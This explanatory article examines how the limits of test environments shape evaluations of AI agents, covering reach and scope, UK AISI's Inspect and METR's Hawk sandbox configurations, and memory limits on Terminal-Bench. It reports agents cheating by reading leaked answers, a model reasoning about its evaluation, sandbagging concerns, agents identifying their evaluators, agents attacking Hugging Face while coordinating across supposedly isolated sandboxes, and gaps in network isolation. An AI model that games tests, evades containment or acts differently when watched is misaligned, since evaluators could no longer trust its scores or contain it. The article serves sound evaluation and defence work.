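# How the limits of a test environment shape what evaluations of AI agents can measure

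## What the perimeter of a test is and why results depend on it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Developers, research groups and government institutes test agents to find out what they can do and how they tend to behave. For each test, the evaluators supply an environment that includes files to work on, programs to run, limits on memory and time, a set of rules, and sometimes a network connection. The result depends on this environment as well as on the model. For example, an agent with the necessary skill may fail because a website it needs is down, or an agent may succeed without working out the solution because somebody left it in a folder.

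### A coding task in a container

In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent has to fix a program that lets people log in with the password field empty. Suppose evaluators set this task up in a container, a bundle of files and software that runs on a computer but stays separate from the rest of it. The container is then the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the agent acts.

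The model usually runs outside the container and produces only text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into action. It sends the model the instructions and a description of the tools. The model responds with a command, such as one to list the files in a directory, and the harness runs it in the container and returns the output. This repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. The harness records every step and, at the end, runs tests to check that the program now rejects an empty password. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the whole exercise. It points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and its harness together.

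Even a test environment this small contains more than the task description mentions. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns designers of command-line tests that the agent can generally access whatever they copy into the container when they build it, so they should add the grading files only just before grading starts. Data left over from earlier attempts can also affect results. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of saved changes to a project) from previous trials.

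### Perimeter, reach and scope

The perimeter of a test is the full set of limits on what the agent can read, run, use up and contact. Evaluators choose some of these limits and overlook others. If they switch off the network but forget to clear an old log, the closed network and the readable log are both part of the perimeter.

An agent's reach is everything it can access or affect, directly or through another system. Its scope is everything the evaluators authorise it to access or affect. In the login task, the reach covers the files in the container. If the container can fetch software packages from an outside server, the reach also covers that server and anything the agent can get that server to do. The scope may be narrower. For example, the instructions might allow the agent to edit the program and install packages but forbid it to touch the tests. Evaluators can change scope and reach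 independently, the scope by editing the instructions and the reach by, for example, closing a network port.

An affordance is a resource or opportunity for action available to the agent inside the perimeter, such as a compiler, a stored password or an open connection. An accounted-for element is any part of the environment inside the perimeter that the evaluators have listed and assessed for its effect on the result. They don't have to remove it. For example, evaluators may know that the agent can search the web, decide that the task should allow this, and report the score as a score with web access.

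An agent can distort a test's results without breaking any rules, by doing something the designers did not list. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed test that used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. An agent stored its results during the warm-up, so the test timed a lookup of about 0.009 milliseconds instead of the algorithm. Storing results is ordinary programming practice, but here it departed from the intended route, the way of solving the task that the designers meant to measure. Shao and colleagues conclude that every available action that can raise the score is in effect part of the task, whether or not the task description covers it. They argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the test keeps that capability necessary for success. They call this property "protocol validity", and the speed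 test lacks it.

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, reach a similar position from security engineering. They use "sandbox" to mean the whole bounded experiment, which has eight components: the system under test, the model of its environment, the boundary, the inputs the experimenter controls, the monitors, the means of intervention, the preserved evidence and the residual risk, which includes conditions the experiment never represented. They hold that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs, so even complete logs cannot support a claim about something the environment did not contain.

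### What each combination of reach and scope lets an evaluator observe

Any given resource may lie inside or outside the agent's reach, and inside or outside its scope.

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| **In reach** | The intended task; results can reflect capability | The agent can overstep; its choice shows propensity, and harm is possible |
| **Out of reach** | The task is unfairly hard or impossible | Nothing to observe, including restraint |

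Capability is what an agent can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the opportunity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines them in nearly the same words. A test of capability needs to put the necessary materials within the agent's reach and within the test's scope. Even then, propensity can affect the results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capability profiles on traits such as risk aversion, and found that differences in those traits led to predictable differences in how well the systems did their tasks. An agent can therefore fail a task within its abilities because it is too cautious or too bold. Grading also introduces errors. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, asked to book a flight, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but failed the test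 as written.

When a test puts an off-limits resource within an agent's reach, it can measure whether the agent refrains from using it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this in 5,874 scenarios, in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each scenario offers two simulated tools that would both complete the task, so the choice between them does not depend on skill. The instructions warn the agent against one tool and explain the consequences of using it. The permitted tool then returns errors, while messages about deadlines or scarce resources raise the pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini had a propensity score of 15.8% when the forbidden tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a harmless one, although the tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. Because the permitted tool never works, these figures describe behaviour under obstruction and should not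 be read as rates for everyday use.

The tools in PropensityBench are imitations, so an agent's bad choice hurts nobody. That protection disappears when an agent can reach real systems, as was the case in two test environments in 2026. Capture-the-flag tests (exercises in retrieving a hidden piece of text) by the security company Irregular were connected to the internet by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute granted internet access on purpose in a cyber range, or simulated network.

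The opposite fault occurs when a task requires a resource that the agent cannot get. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks. The causes included search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define task validity as the condition that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the capability in question. Shortcuts violate this condition and produce false successes, while impossible tasks produce false failures.

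According to Anthropic, a success rate of zero over many trials is more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable agent. To confirm that a task is possible, Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution that passes all the checks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) adds that this solution must use only the information the agent has, and that evaluators should run it again after closing a loophole, since the fix can make the task impossible.

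A clean record is not evidence of restraint toward resources that are neither in scope nor in reach. An agent in a container without a network connection cannot contact outside systems, so even a thousand such runs do not show that it would hold back if it had a connection. A blocked attempt may leave a trace in the log, which is evidence of propensity, but an absence of attempts may only mean that the agent saw nothing to try. To observe restraint, evaluators have to put the forbidden resource, or a convincing imitation of it, within reach. A tightly closed test is therefore safer to run but less informative about propensity.

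### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Reach can grow during a test, because an agent can use one affordance to obtain another. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, proposed a vocabulary that allows for this. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published their paper in November 2023. It distinguishes three sets of behaviours:

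- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chat model saved on a disk that nobody has loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it currently has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet access lacks web browsing as a contextual capability.
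- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with affordances that it could eventually make available to itself from its present position. The paper's example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, find a calculator and add them there.

Every contextual capability is also reachable, and every reachable capability is also absolute. Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's access, even if the model stays the same.

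Because of this distinction, an agent's success in a test is more conclusive than its failure. If the agent succeeds, the behaviour was reachable inside that perimeter and is therefore among its absolute capabilities. If it fails, it may still have the absolute capability, and the failure may be due to a missing affordance, an unhelpful propensity or bad luck. The calculator example also shows why the purpose of a test must be decided before its perimeter. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned arithmetic must remove the browser, while an auditor who wants to know what the system could bring about once released should include it.

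Evaluators find the contextual set easier to describe because they can list what they put in the container. To list what is reachable, they have to predict what the agent will do with those contents, which depends on the agent. A stronger model may be able to reach more from the same container. Shao and colleagues call for a fresh audit after any change to the tasks, agents, harness or scoring, because a stronger agent may discover a shortcut that earlier ones did not use.

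### One hundred runs and a leaked answer

Suppose that evaluators run an agent 100 times on a task and it succeeds 40 times. They read the records and find that in 12 of the 40 successes, the agent read the answer in a file that should not have been there. They can report the result in three ways.

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Calculation | Score | Assumption, if the score is to estimate skill without the leak |
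|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 40 of 100 | 40% | All 12 would have succeeded anyway |
| Count as failures | 28 of 100 | 28% | None of the 12 would have succeeded |
| Discard | 28 of 88 | 31.8% | The 12 would have succeeded as often as the other 88 |

Let *k* be the number of those 12 runs that would have succeeded by the intended route if the file had been absent. If removing the file changed nothing else, the other 88 runs would still have produced 28 successes, and the success rate would be (28 + *k*)/100. Because *k* is between 0 and 12, the rate is between 28% and 40%. Discarding the 12 runs amounts to setting *k* at 12 × 28/88, or about 3.8, which gives 31.8% again. This assumes that the 12 runs would have succeeded as often as the other 88, which is a poor assumption if the agent turned to the file mainly when it was stuck.

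Evaluators may also decide how to count the 12 for reasons unrelated to estimation. They may count them as failures because the rules forbade reading the file, or as successes because the skill they care about includes finding information that others have left accessible. Both choices are defensible, but they define different tasks.

The range from 28% to 40% depends on its condition. If some of the 60 failed runs spent time looking for a leaked answer, closing the leak could turn a few of them into successes and push the rate above 40%. If the repair damages the task, the rate could fall below 28%. The range also depends on how many leaks were detected. Shao and colleagues checked their automated audit against human labels on one set of 53 records, and it caught 29 of the 38 cases (76%) in which the agent had copied its solution from a source. If the 12 known cases were likewise only 76%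 of the true number, about four of the 28 apparently honest successes would be leaks too, and the lower end of the range would drop to about 24%. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since with 100 runs, rates of this size have a standard error of between four and five percentage points.

Rerunning the task with the leak closed replaces the guess about *k* with a measurement. Shao and colleagues define the "Mislead gap" as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. If the agent scored 33% on the repaired task, the gap in the example would be seven percentage points. They argue that without this comparison, an audit can show that the agent used a shortcut but not how much the shortcut changed the score.

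The same 12 runs also bear on propensity, but the denominator is then the number of runs in which the agent came across the file. If it came across the file in all 100 runs, it used the answer in at least 12% of them. If it came across the file in only 20, it used the answer in at least 60% of those. Whether using the answer counts as going beyond the task depends on whether the scope excluded the file and whether the agent had any way of knowing that.

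The same choice arises in real evaluations, with larger stakes. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests advanced models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, its usual practice, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the informative long tasks were left with no data. METR doesn't regard any of these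 estimates as robust. It also believes that the wording of the task and the harness's instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate also depends partly on the test.

### Scores that belong to stated conditions

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, base a reporting rule on this dependence. In their opening example, two language models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, with the same environment, grading and budget, the difference supports a claim about the models under those conditions. If each model ran in a separately optimised agent, the scores are a comparison of complete systems, and the four-point difference may be due to better memory management rather than a better model. If the evaluators hold the agent constant and deliberately vary its surroundings, they are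 measuring robustness.

Evaluators should therefore declare a candidate boundary and a condition policy before they combine any scores. The candidate boundary specifies which components belong to the thing under test. The condition policy specifies whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed, is equivalent across candidates, or varies over a set announced in advance. Any material difference that falls under neither declaration is a confound. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare a score to a wind tunnel measurement, which is valid for the airflow and mounting that the engineers used but not necessarily for conditions they did not test.

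Microsoft's Azure service may block a request under its content policy before the model has generated anything, and a grader that checks only final answers will record this as a failure at the task. BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, has no fixed collection of documents, so its results depend on the search service and on the state of the web that day. BrowseComp-Plus supplies a fixed collection, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

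Zhu, Sun and colleagues consider the objection that sandboxes sacrifice "ecological validity", the resemblance between a test and the situation it represents. A closed environment may leave out things that matter in use, such as pages that change. They reply that not every environment has to be frozen. Candidates in a model comparison need matching specifications and external conditions, but their runs may still unfold differently. They consider WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, both realistic and reproducible. Comparisons of complete systems may use the live web if all candidates have the same task distribution, access policy, grading and resource budget. They see controlled and live tests as complementary, and think claims based on either should state the test's environment policy.

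The reply works as a defence of fair comparison, since two models tested in the same artificial surroundings can still be compared with each other. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how either model would behave elsewhere, and the paper concedes that no finite set of variations can establish robustness in every setting and that safety-focused evaluations need further study. Realism matters more for measuring propensity than skill, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Evaluators can also declare only the perimeter they know about, so if they overlook a file or network connection when setting up the test, they will also omit it from the policy.

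## How evaluators specify isolation: UK AISI's Inspect toolkit and METR's Hawk

Evaluators specify much of a test's isolation in configuration files, which software turns into limits on what the agent can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) develops Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, and METR built its own evaluation platform, Hawk, on top of it. Both organisations publish documentation detailed enough to show where the limits come from and where they can differ from what the evaluator intended.

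### Tooling, host and network

In August 2025, AISI released a set of sandboxing plug-ins for Inspect. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect serves as the harness, and both it and the model stay outside the sandbox. One plug-in uses Docker Compose, which manages groups of containers. Another uses Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines and can simulate more complex environments. A third, for high-risk tests, uses Proxmox to run virtual machines, which imitate whole computers. AISI is currently most concerned that agents will damage infrastructure by accident, but it also tests whether they can escape from a sandbox.

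A protocol published with the plug-ins classifies isolation along three axes: tooling, host and network.

The tooling axis restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. A model that can only return text cannot delete files on a server, but evaluators also cannot test whether it can repair a program by running it and reading the errors. AISI developed the toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran Python code but gave the agent no access to the internet or a file system.

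The host axis protects the machine that runs the sandbox. An ordinary container shares that machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes stronger options. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, while Kata and Nitro Sandboxes run each container, or the whole sandbox, in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. These protections can change test results. Older 32-bit programs do not run under Kata. With Kata's tightest network setting, a loop started about 35 programs per second, compared with about 410 on the open setting. An agent compiling a large program on the tightest setting could run out of time even if its work is sound.

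Strong host isolation also prevents evaluators from seeing whether the agent would have escaped from a weaker sandbox. Escape tests are harder to score under gVisor because it imitates some sensitive parts of the system, which then appear open but don't give access to the real machine. METR therefore tells evaluators to score these tests by whether the agent reached the host.

The network axis controls an agent's contact with external systems, including the internet. When the network is closed, evaluators cannot measure how well the agent researches a question online or observe whether it shows restraint toward those systems.

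An evaluator can set the axes of isolation separately. A virtual machine with open internet access has strong host isolation and almost no network isolation, so it protects the evaluator's computers but not anyone else's. AISI recommends matching containment to the risk of the work.

### A missing line in a configuration file

An evaluator who uses Docker with Inspect can give a test internet access without meaning to. A Docker Compose file lists the containers that a test needs, along with settings such as memory limits and network access. According to *Sandboxing*, a page in Inspect's documentation, Inspect generates a file that disables network access if the evaluator does not supply one. If the evaluator does supply a file, Inspect uses that instead, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default unless the file disables it.

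An evaluator who adds a file only to limit memory may therefore also connect the agent to the internet. Including the line `network_mode: none` prevents this. If the line is missing, evaluators can't tell from the task description, and a capable agent might find a published solution online that they would count as its own work.

The contents of the sandbox can also change even if nobody edits the configuration. Inspect's default container uses a public image, which is a packaged file system. The publisher can move the image's label to a newer version, so two runs with the same configuration may use different software. AISI advises evaluators who want to control such updates to specify the image by its digest, a code that identifies one exact version.

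### One evaluation in Hawk

Hawk has the opposite default. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox on Hawk's Kubernetes system can contact only the cluster's name server and the other containers in the same run, unless its configuration explicitly allows internet access.

A security exercise might use three containers: one for the agent, one for a web server it has to attack, and one for a scorer that holds hidden tests. The task's author describes the containers in a Compose file and chooses among several network settings.

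| Setting in the Compose file | Internet access | Access to the run's other containers |
|---|---|---|
| `network_mode: none` | No | No |
| A network with `internal: true` | No | Only those on the same network |
| No setting | No, unless another container in the run opens it | All, if the file defines no networks |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Yes, to every site | All, if the file defines no networks |
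| One ordinary network that every container joins | Yes | Yes |

The author puts the agent and the web server on an internal network and gives the scorer `network_mode: none`. The agent can attack the server, but neither can reach the internet, and the agent cannot connect to the scorer.

The person who launches the evaluation writes a second file, which sets an isolation level for the whole batch of tasks. At the "standard" level, the task's file determines the sandbox's network access. At the "strict" level, the batch file overrides the task's file, and the sandbox can contact only the outside hosts listed in the batch file. If the batch file lists no hosts and the task is configured for internet access, Hawk blocks the evaluation from starting.

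When Hawk loads the task, it translates the settings into rules for Cilium, the software that filters traffic between containers in the cluster. Hawk rejects some combinations of settings that it cannot enforce. Internet access applies to the whole sandbox, except for containers set to `none`, so Hawk would reject a file that connected the agent to the internet and left the web server on an internal network. If the agent needs only a few outside sites, the task's author can list them by name in a Kubernetes configuration file, and everything else stays blocked.

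Some mistakes produce no error message at this stage. If the task needs two websites but the strict batch file names only one, Hawk drops the other, and the agent's requests to it fail during the run. Anyone who looks only at the scores may think the agent lacked skill. METR recommends a small trial run before a large one.

During the run, a trusted program known as the runner calls the model and passes commands to the containers through the Kubernetes control interface, which the network rules do not affect. The runner can therefore read the agent's files and start the hidden tests even though the scorer has no network connection. The sandbox never receives the credentials for calling the model, so the agent cannot take them from its container.

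Hawk blocks certain destinations regardless of the task's settings, including the private network of METR's cloud installation, the cloud services that issue identities and credentials to machines, and the containers of other runs. Traffic allowed out of the cluster leaves through one shared public address. A website that limits requests per address would therefore count requests from all the runs together, so a busy run could cause failures in another.

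The method of enforcing isolation can also interfere with the task. In one strict configuration, a sandbox has no network card and reaches the internet through a proxy, which relays its traffic. The proxy accepts each connection before contacting the destination, so when an agent scans an outside machine, every port appears open. A test of network scanning would then give misleading results for a competent agent. METR warns users about this and suggests other configurations for such tasks.

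Hawk does not yet test its own isolation before a run. For sensitive evaluations, METR advises users to generate the final settings and check that they allow connections only to the intended destinations. It also recommends that a person approve the agent's actions as they happen, since network rules limit which destinations an agent can reach but not what it does there.

People who attempt the tasks to provide a human baseline log in from outside, so Hawk opens an entry port for them that agents' sandboxes lack. METR acknowledges that a person with this access could connect an isolated sandbox to their own computer, but accepts the risk because it has chosen whom to admit. Anyone comparing agents' and people's completion times should still check whether both had the same resources.

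### Keeping parallel runs apart

Evaluators often run the same task many times at once. Inspect creates a separate sandbox for each run, even when one configuration file describes them all. Hawk also labels each run's containers, and its network rules limit each container's outgoing traffic to containers with the same label and permitted destinations outside the cluster. The runs share a section of the cluster, but METR warns that this section is not a barrier in itself, so the separation depends entirely on the rules.

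Keeping runs separate matters for the statistics as well as for security. A 40% success rate over 100 runs has a standard error of about five percentage points if the runs are independent. They are not independent if, for example, one agent can find another's notes. If every pair of runs has a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average over *n* runs is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. Even a correlation of 0.05 would raise the standard error from five points to about 12.

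Agents in separate sandboxes can exchange information even when direct connections between the sandboxes are blocked, if both can write to the same public website. In AISI's cyber range, agents used what other agents had left online. To treat such runs as independent, evaluators would have to check the shared sites as well as the traffic inside the cluster.

### The same file on different systems

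A Compose file without a network setting gives the agent internet access under plain Docker but not on Hawk's Kubernetes system. A reference solution that downloads a package may therefore work on the task author's laptop and fail on Hawk. If another group runs a Hawk task under Docker, its agents may be able to read online solutions that METR's agents could not.

Even when a setting means the same thing on Docker and Hawk, the two systems implement it differently. With `network_mode: none`, Docker removes the container's network connection, while Hawk applies a rule that denies all traffic. Hawk also always blocks access to its cloud infrastructure and to other runs, but these blocks do not apply under Docker. On cloud services such as EC2 and Modal, isolation depends on the service and how the operator has set it up, and METR tells users to verify it before relying on it. Two installations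 of Hawk may also differ, since each operator chooses whether "standard" or "strict" is the default.

The configuration file therefore does not fully describe the conditions that produced a score. Reproducing the result also requires knowing which system ran the file, what defaults it used, and what network rules it enforced.

### Indirect reach

Network rules govern the connections a container makes, but not what a permitted service does next. If an agent may contact service A, and A fetches pages from website B on request, the agent can reach B even though B is not listed in any configuration file. This indirect reach can extend through several services.

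Some model providers run web search and code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's rules have no effect. METR advises evaluators to treat these tools as network access and to leave them off in high-risk tests, unless the test is about those tools. Inspect's web search tool also works outside the sandbox, so an agent in a container with `network_mode: none` may still receive search results. A report that mentions only the container's setting would make the test seem offline, even though the agent could have looked up the answer.

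If an evaluator permits an address that belongs to a load balancer, a machine that distributes traffic for many websites, the agent can reach every site behind it. Permitted services can also let the agent send information out. A package index, for example, supplies software but may accept uploads too.

On many strict runs, Hawk's proxy reduces this outward reach by letting the agent send named hosts only requests that fetch information. A limited exception for code-hosting sites such as GitHub lets the agent copy a project but not upload changes. METR notes that the rule limits the type of request, but not the information a request may contain or what the host does in response.

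To account for what an agent can reach indirectly, an evaluator has to check what each permitted service can contact, store and change. One solution is to replace the live service with a fixed copy, as BrowseComp-Plus does for web search. The copy is easier to describe and reproduce, but the evaluation can no longer measure what the agent might have done with the real service.

Such oversights can have serious consequences outside the test. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in that incident had been communicating with one another.

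### What an agent can learn from inside a sandbox

A perimeter also determines what an agent can find out about the people testing it. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked all external network access except through internal proxies to language models.

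The agent identified AISI by name from references in network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username left in the container's settings. It also worked out which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using, and how the platform directed and authenticated requests to models. One of the permitted model services returned more than a thousand fine-tuned model names, from which the agent reconstructed an accurate timeline of AISI's research themes.

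After each round, the researchers removed or disguised some of this information, and the agent repeatedly recovered it in other ways. The researchers had told the agent to investigate, so the result shows that it could find such clues but does not measure how often an agent would look for them during an ordinary task. The result also comes from one agent on one platform.

The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, based on how it was deployed and what it knew of AISI's work. Such awareness threatens the validity of a test, and AISI is particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability.

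The size of the error depends on how often the agent recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent recognises the test, *r* its rate of overstepping when it thinks the setting is real, and *t* its rate when it knows it is in a test. The evaluators will observe a rate of (1 − *p*)*r* + *pt*. If, for example, *p* is 60%, *r* is 20% and *t* is 5%, they will observe 11%, little more than half of *r*. The observed rate can also be too high, if the agent oversteps more often because it thinks nothing in the test is real. Later experiments examined how models judge whether a setting is real, but evaluators cannot work out *p* from the observed rate alone.

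Removing every identifying detail may not help, since an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test, as AISI points out. A more realistic environment needs plausible files, names and services, and evaluators have to account for each one. If the agent can also reach outside services, its requests to those services may include whatever it has learned about its evaluators.

### Agents that read the source code of their world

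Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran into similar problems in an experiment with a very different purpose. In *Is this machine playing?*, they gave coding agents control of a body on a simulated island, with no assigned goal, and asked whether the agents' behaviour met established criteria for play. The main experiment had thirteen runs of thirty hours each. The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented games and tested the physics of their world.

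In some early runs without a sandbox, agents read the source code that defined the island, or found parallel runs and began to interact with them. Some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started to write notes about what it might be testing. Cloos and colleagues then placed each agent in a sandbox with its own view of the file system and a network connection only to the island.

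Without that change, the main findings would have been hard to interpret. The researchers wanted to know what the agents could discover by exploring, but an agent that has read the source code can look up the physics instead. They also compared the activities that different agents developed from identical starting conditions, and that comparison requires that the agents can't copy one another. The appendix shows that these problems can occur, but not how common they are, because it doesn't give the number of early runs affected.

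Although the island ran in a sandbox, the researchers did not know all of its rules. Several agents discovered that they could throw objects farther by jumping first, because a thrown object kept part of the body's speed. An AI coding tool had added this rule while writing the island's program, without the researchers specifying it. The surprise was welcome in a study of open-ended exploration, but in a test with a fixed throwing target, the same rule could have given agents a shortcut that the designers had never considered.

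### What to measure and record

Singh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that these cases illustrate. In a containment breach, the test causes harm outside its environment. In evidentiary corruption, the test environment or its records no longer support the conclusion people draw from them. For example, an agent that reads the source code of its test environment may invalidate the result without harming anyone.

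To assess the evidence from a sandbox, they propose fifteen dimensions. Several apply mainly to robots and industrial equipment, such as the realism of motors and the timing of control signals. Those most relevant to software agents include:

- controllability, the ability to vary the scenario and its conditions;
- observability, the ability to capture what the agent did and the true state of the environment;
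- containment, the ability to limit harm;
- reproducibility, the ability to run the experiment again with the same versions and settings;
- network realism, the match between the simulated network and the one that the claim concerns.

Reviewers grade each dimension as strong, moderate, weak or absent for a given claim. Under the paper's weakest-evidence rule, the claim can be graded no higher than the weakest dimension it requires: *L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), where *L*(*D*) is the highest grade claim *D* can receive and *e*(*d*) is the grade of each required dimension *d*.

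In one worked example, agents do well on simulated websites and tools, and somebody concludes that they can operate safely on real accounts. Observability and reproducibility may be strong, but nobody has shown that the permission controls would contain an agent with access to real accounts. The grade for containment is therefore absent, and the safety claim is unsupported. The results can still support the narrower claim that the agents completed the tasks with the simulated tools. The grades depend on judgement, and the paper reports no new experiments with them. It also cautions that a strong grade is not a probability of safety.

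The paper lists six kinds of records that a reviewer needs. For the security exercise with three containers, they might look like this:

| Record | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Task instructions, starting files and the version of the web server |
| Platform | Container images, isolation level, type of kernel and enforced network rules |
| Execution | The agent's commands, their output and any intervention by the evaluators |
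| Ground truth | The real state of the server, checked independently of the agent's account |
| Perturbation | Faults or attacks that the evaluators introduced |
| Governance | The authorised scope and the decision that relied on the result |

A configuration file alone doesn't prove that an agent was contained. Singh and colleagues require a record that the relevant control was active during the run. Hawk's proxy can supply part of this evidence by logging the requests it passes on and some of those it refuses. METR cautions that the log can lose entries, so the agent may have attempted requests that don't appear in it. When an evaluator allows full internet access on certain types of sandbox, traffic bypasses the proxy and Hawk keeps no such log. The evaluator then has to work out what the agent contacted from its commands and their output, which may not show every connection a program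 made.

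## Limits on memory, time and tokens in coding and cyber tests

The configuration files that control an agent's network access also set how much memory and processing power it can use. Evaluators set other limits in the harness, such as a deadline or a maximum number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. All these limits belong to the perimeter, and changing them can raise or lower a score even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same.

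### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, such as compiling software or fitting a statistical model. Its designers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own Kubernetes cluster, the scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to differences in how its cluster and the leaderboard's system enforced the recommendations.

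Container software lets users set a guaranteed memory allocation, which the machine reserves in advance, and a hard limit, above which the system kills the container. If the hard limit is higher, the container can temporarily exceed its guaranteed allocation. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which allowed containers to exceed their allocation temporarily.

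To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1x) to no cap. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks throughout.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| 3x | 2.1% | No difference beyond noise (*p* = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

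Between 1x and 3x, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the success rate rose by almost 4. Runs saved from crashing can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise. Anthropic attributes the further gain to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software libraries or running memory-intensive tests.

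The turning point at about 3x applies to this benchmark, and Anthropic expects it to differ on others. The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, but its size varied. Anthropic also tested SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported bugs in real software projects, using 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because these tasks need less memory.

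Anthropic recommends that evaluators specify both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, and set them far enough apart that runs aren't killed by accident but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. If a trial is too small, noise can hide a real difference, so the method requires enough runs to detect any difference that would matter.

### The cost of losing 6% of runs at random

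Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks when it has enough memory, and a memory limit then kills 6% of its runs at random. The other 94% finish, and 60% of those succeed, so the score is 0.94 × 60% = 56.4%, which is 3.6 percentage points lower than it would be without the limit.

The leading models often score within a few points of each other. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard, as of 1 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had 87.64%, GPT-6 Astra 87.27% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.77%, all with the same harness. First and third place were 1.87 points apart. Losing runs at random lowers a model's score in proportion to that score, so a stronger model loses more points. If Opus 5.5 alone lost 6% of its runs at random, its score would fall by about 5.3 points to 82.4%, moving it from first to third among these models.

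If all three models lost 6% of their runs at random, their expected order would stay the same. The danger is in comparing scores from different setups, such as figures published by different companies. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points until readers know that the configurations match.

A loss of 3.6 points is also hard to notice. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. More runs would average out this variation but not the loss from the memory limit. If the kills were random, evaluators could correct for them by discarding the killed runs, since 56.4 out of the remaining 94 is again 60%.

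### Why memory kills are rarely random

An agent's memory use depends heavily on the commands it chooses. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that the software around a coding agent used a steady amount of about 185 megabytes, while running tests or installing packages pushed the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. Almost all of these bursts (98.5%) occurred during tool calls. Commands in one medical imaging project averaged a peak of 4 gigabytes, 13.7 times the 291 megabytes needed in a video streaming project. A hard limit of 2 gigabytes would regularly stop work on the first project but never affect the second.

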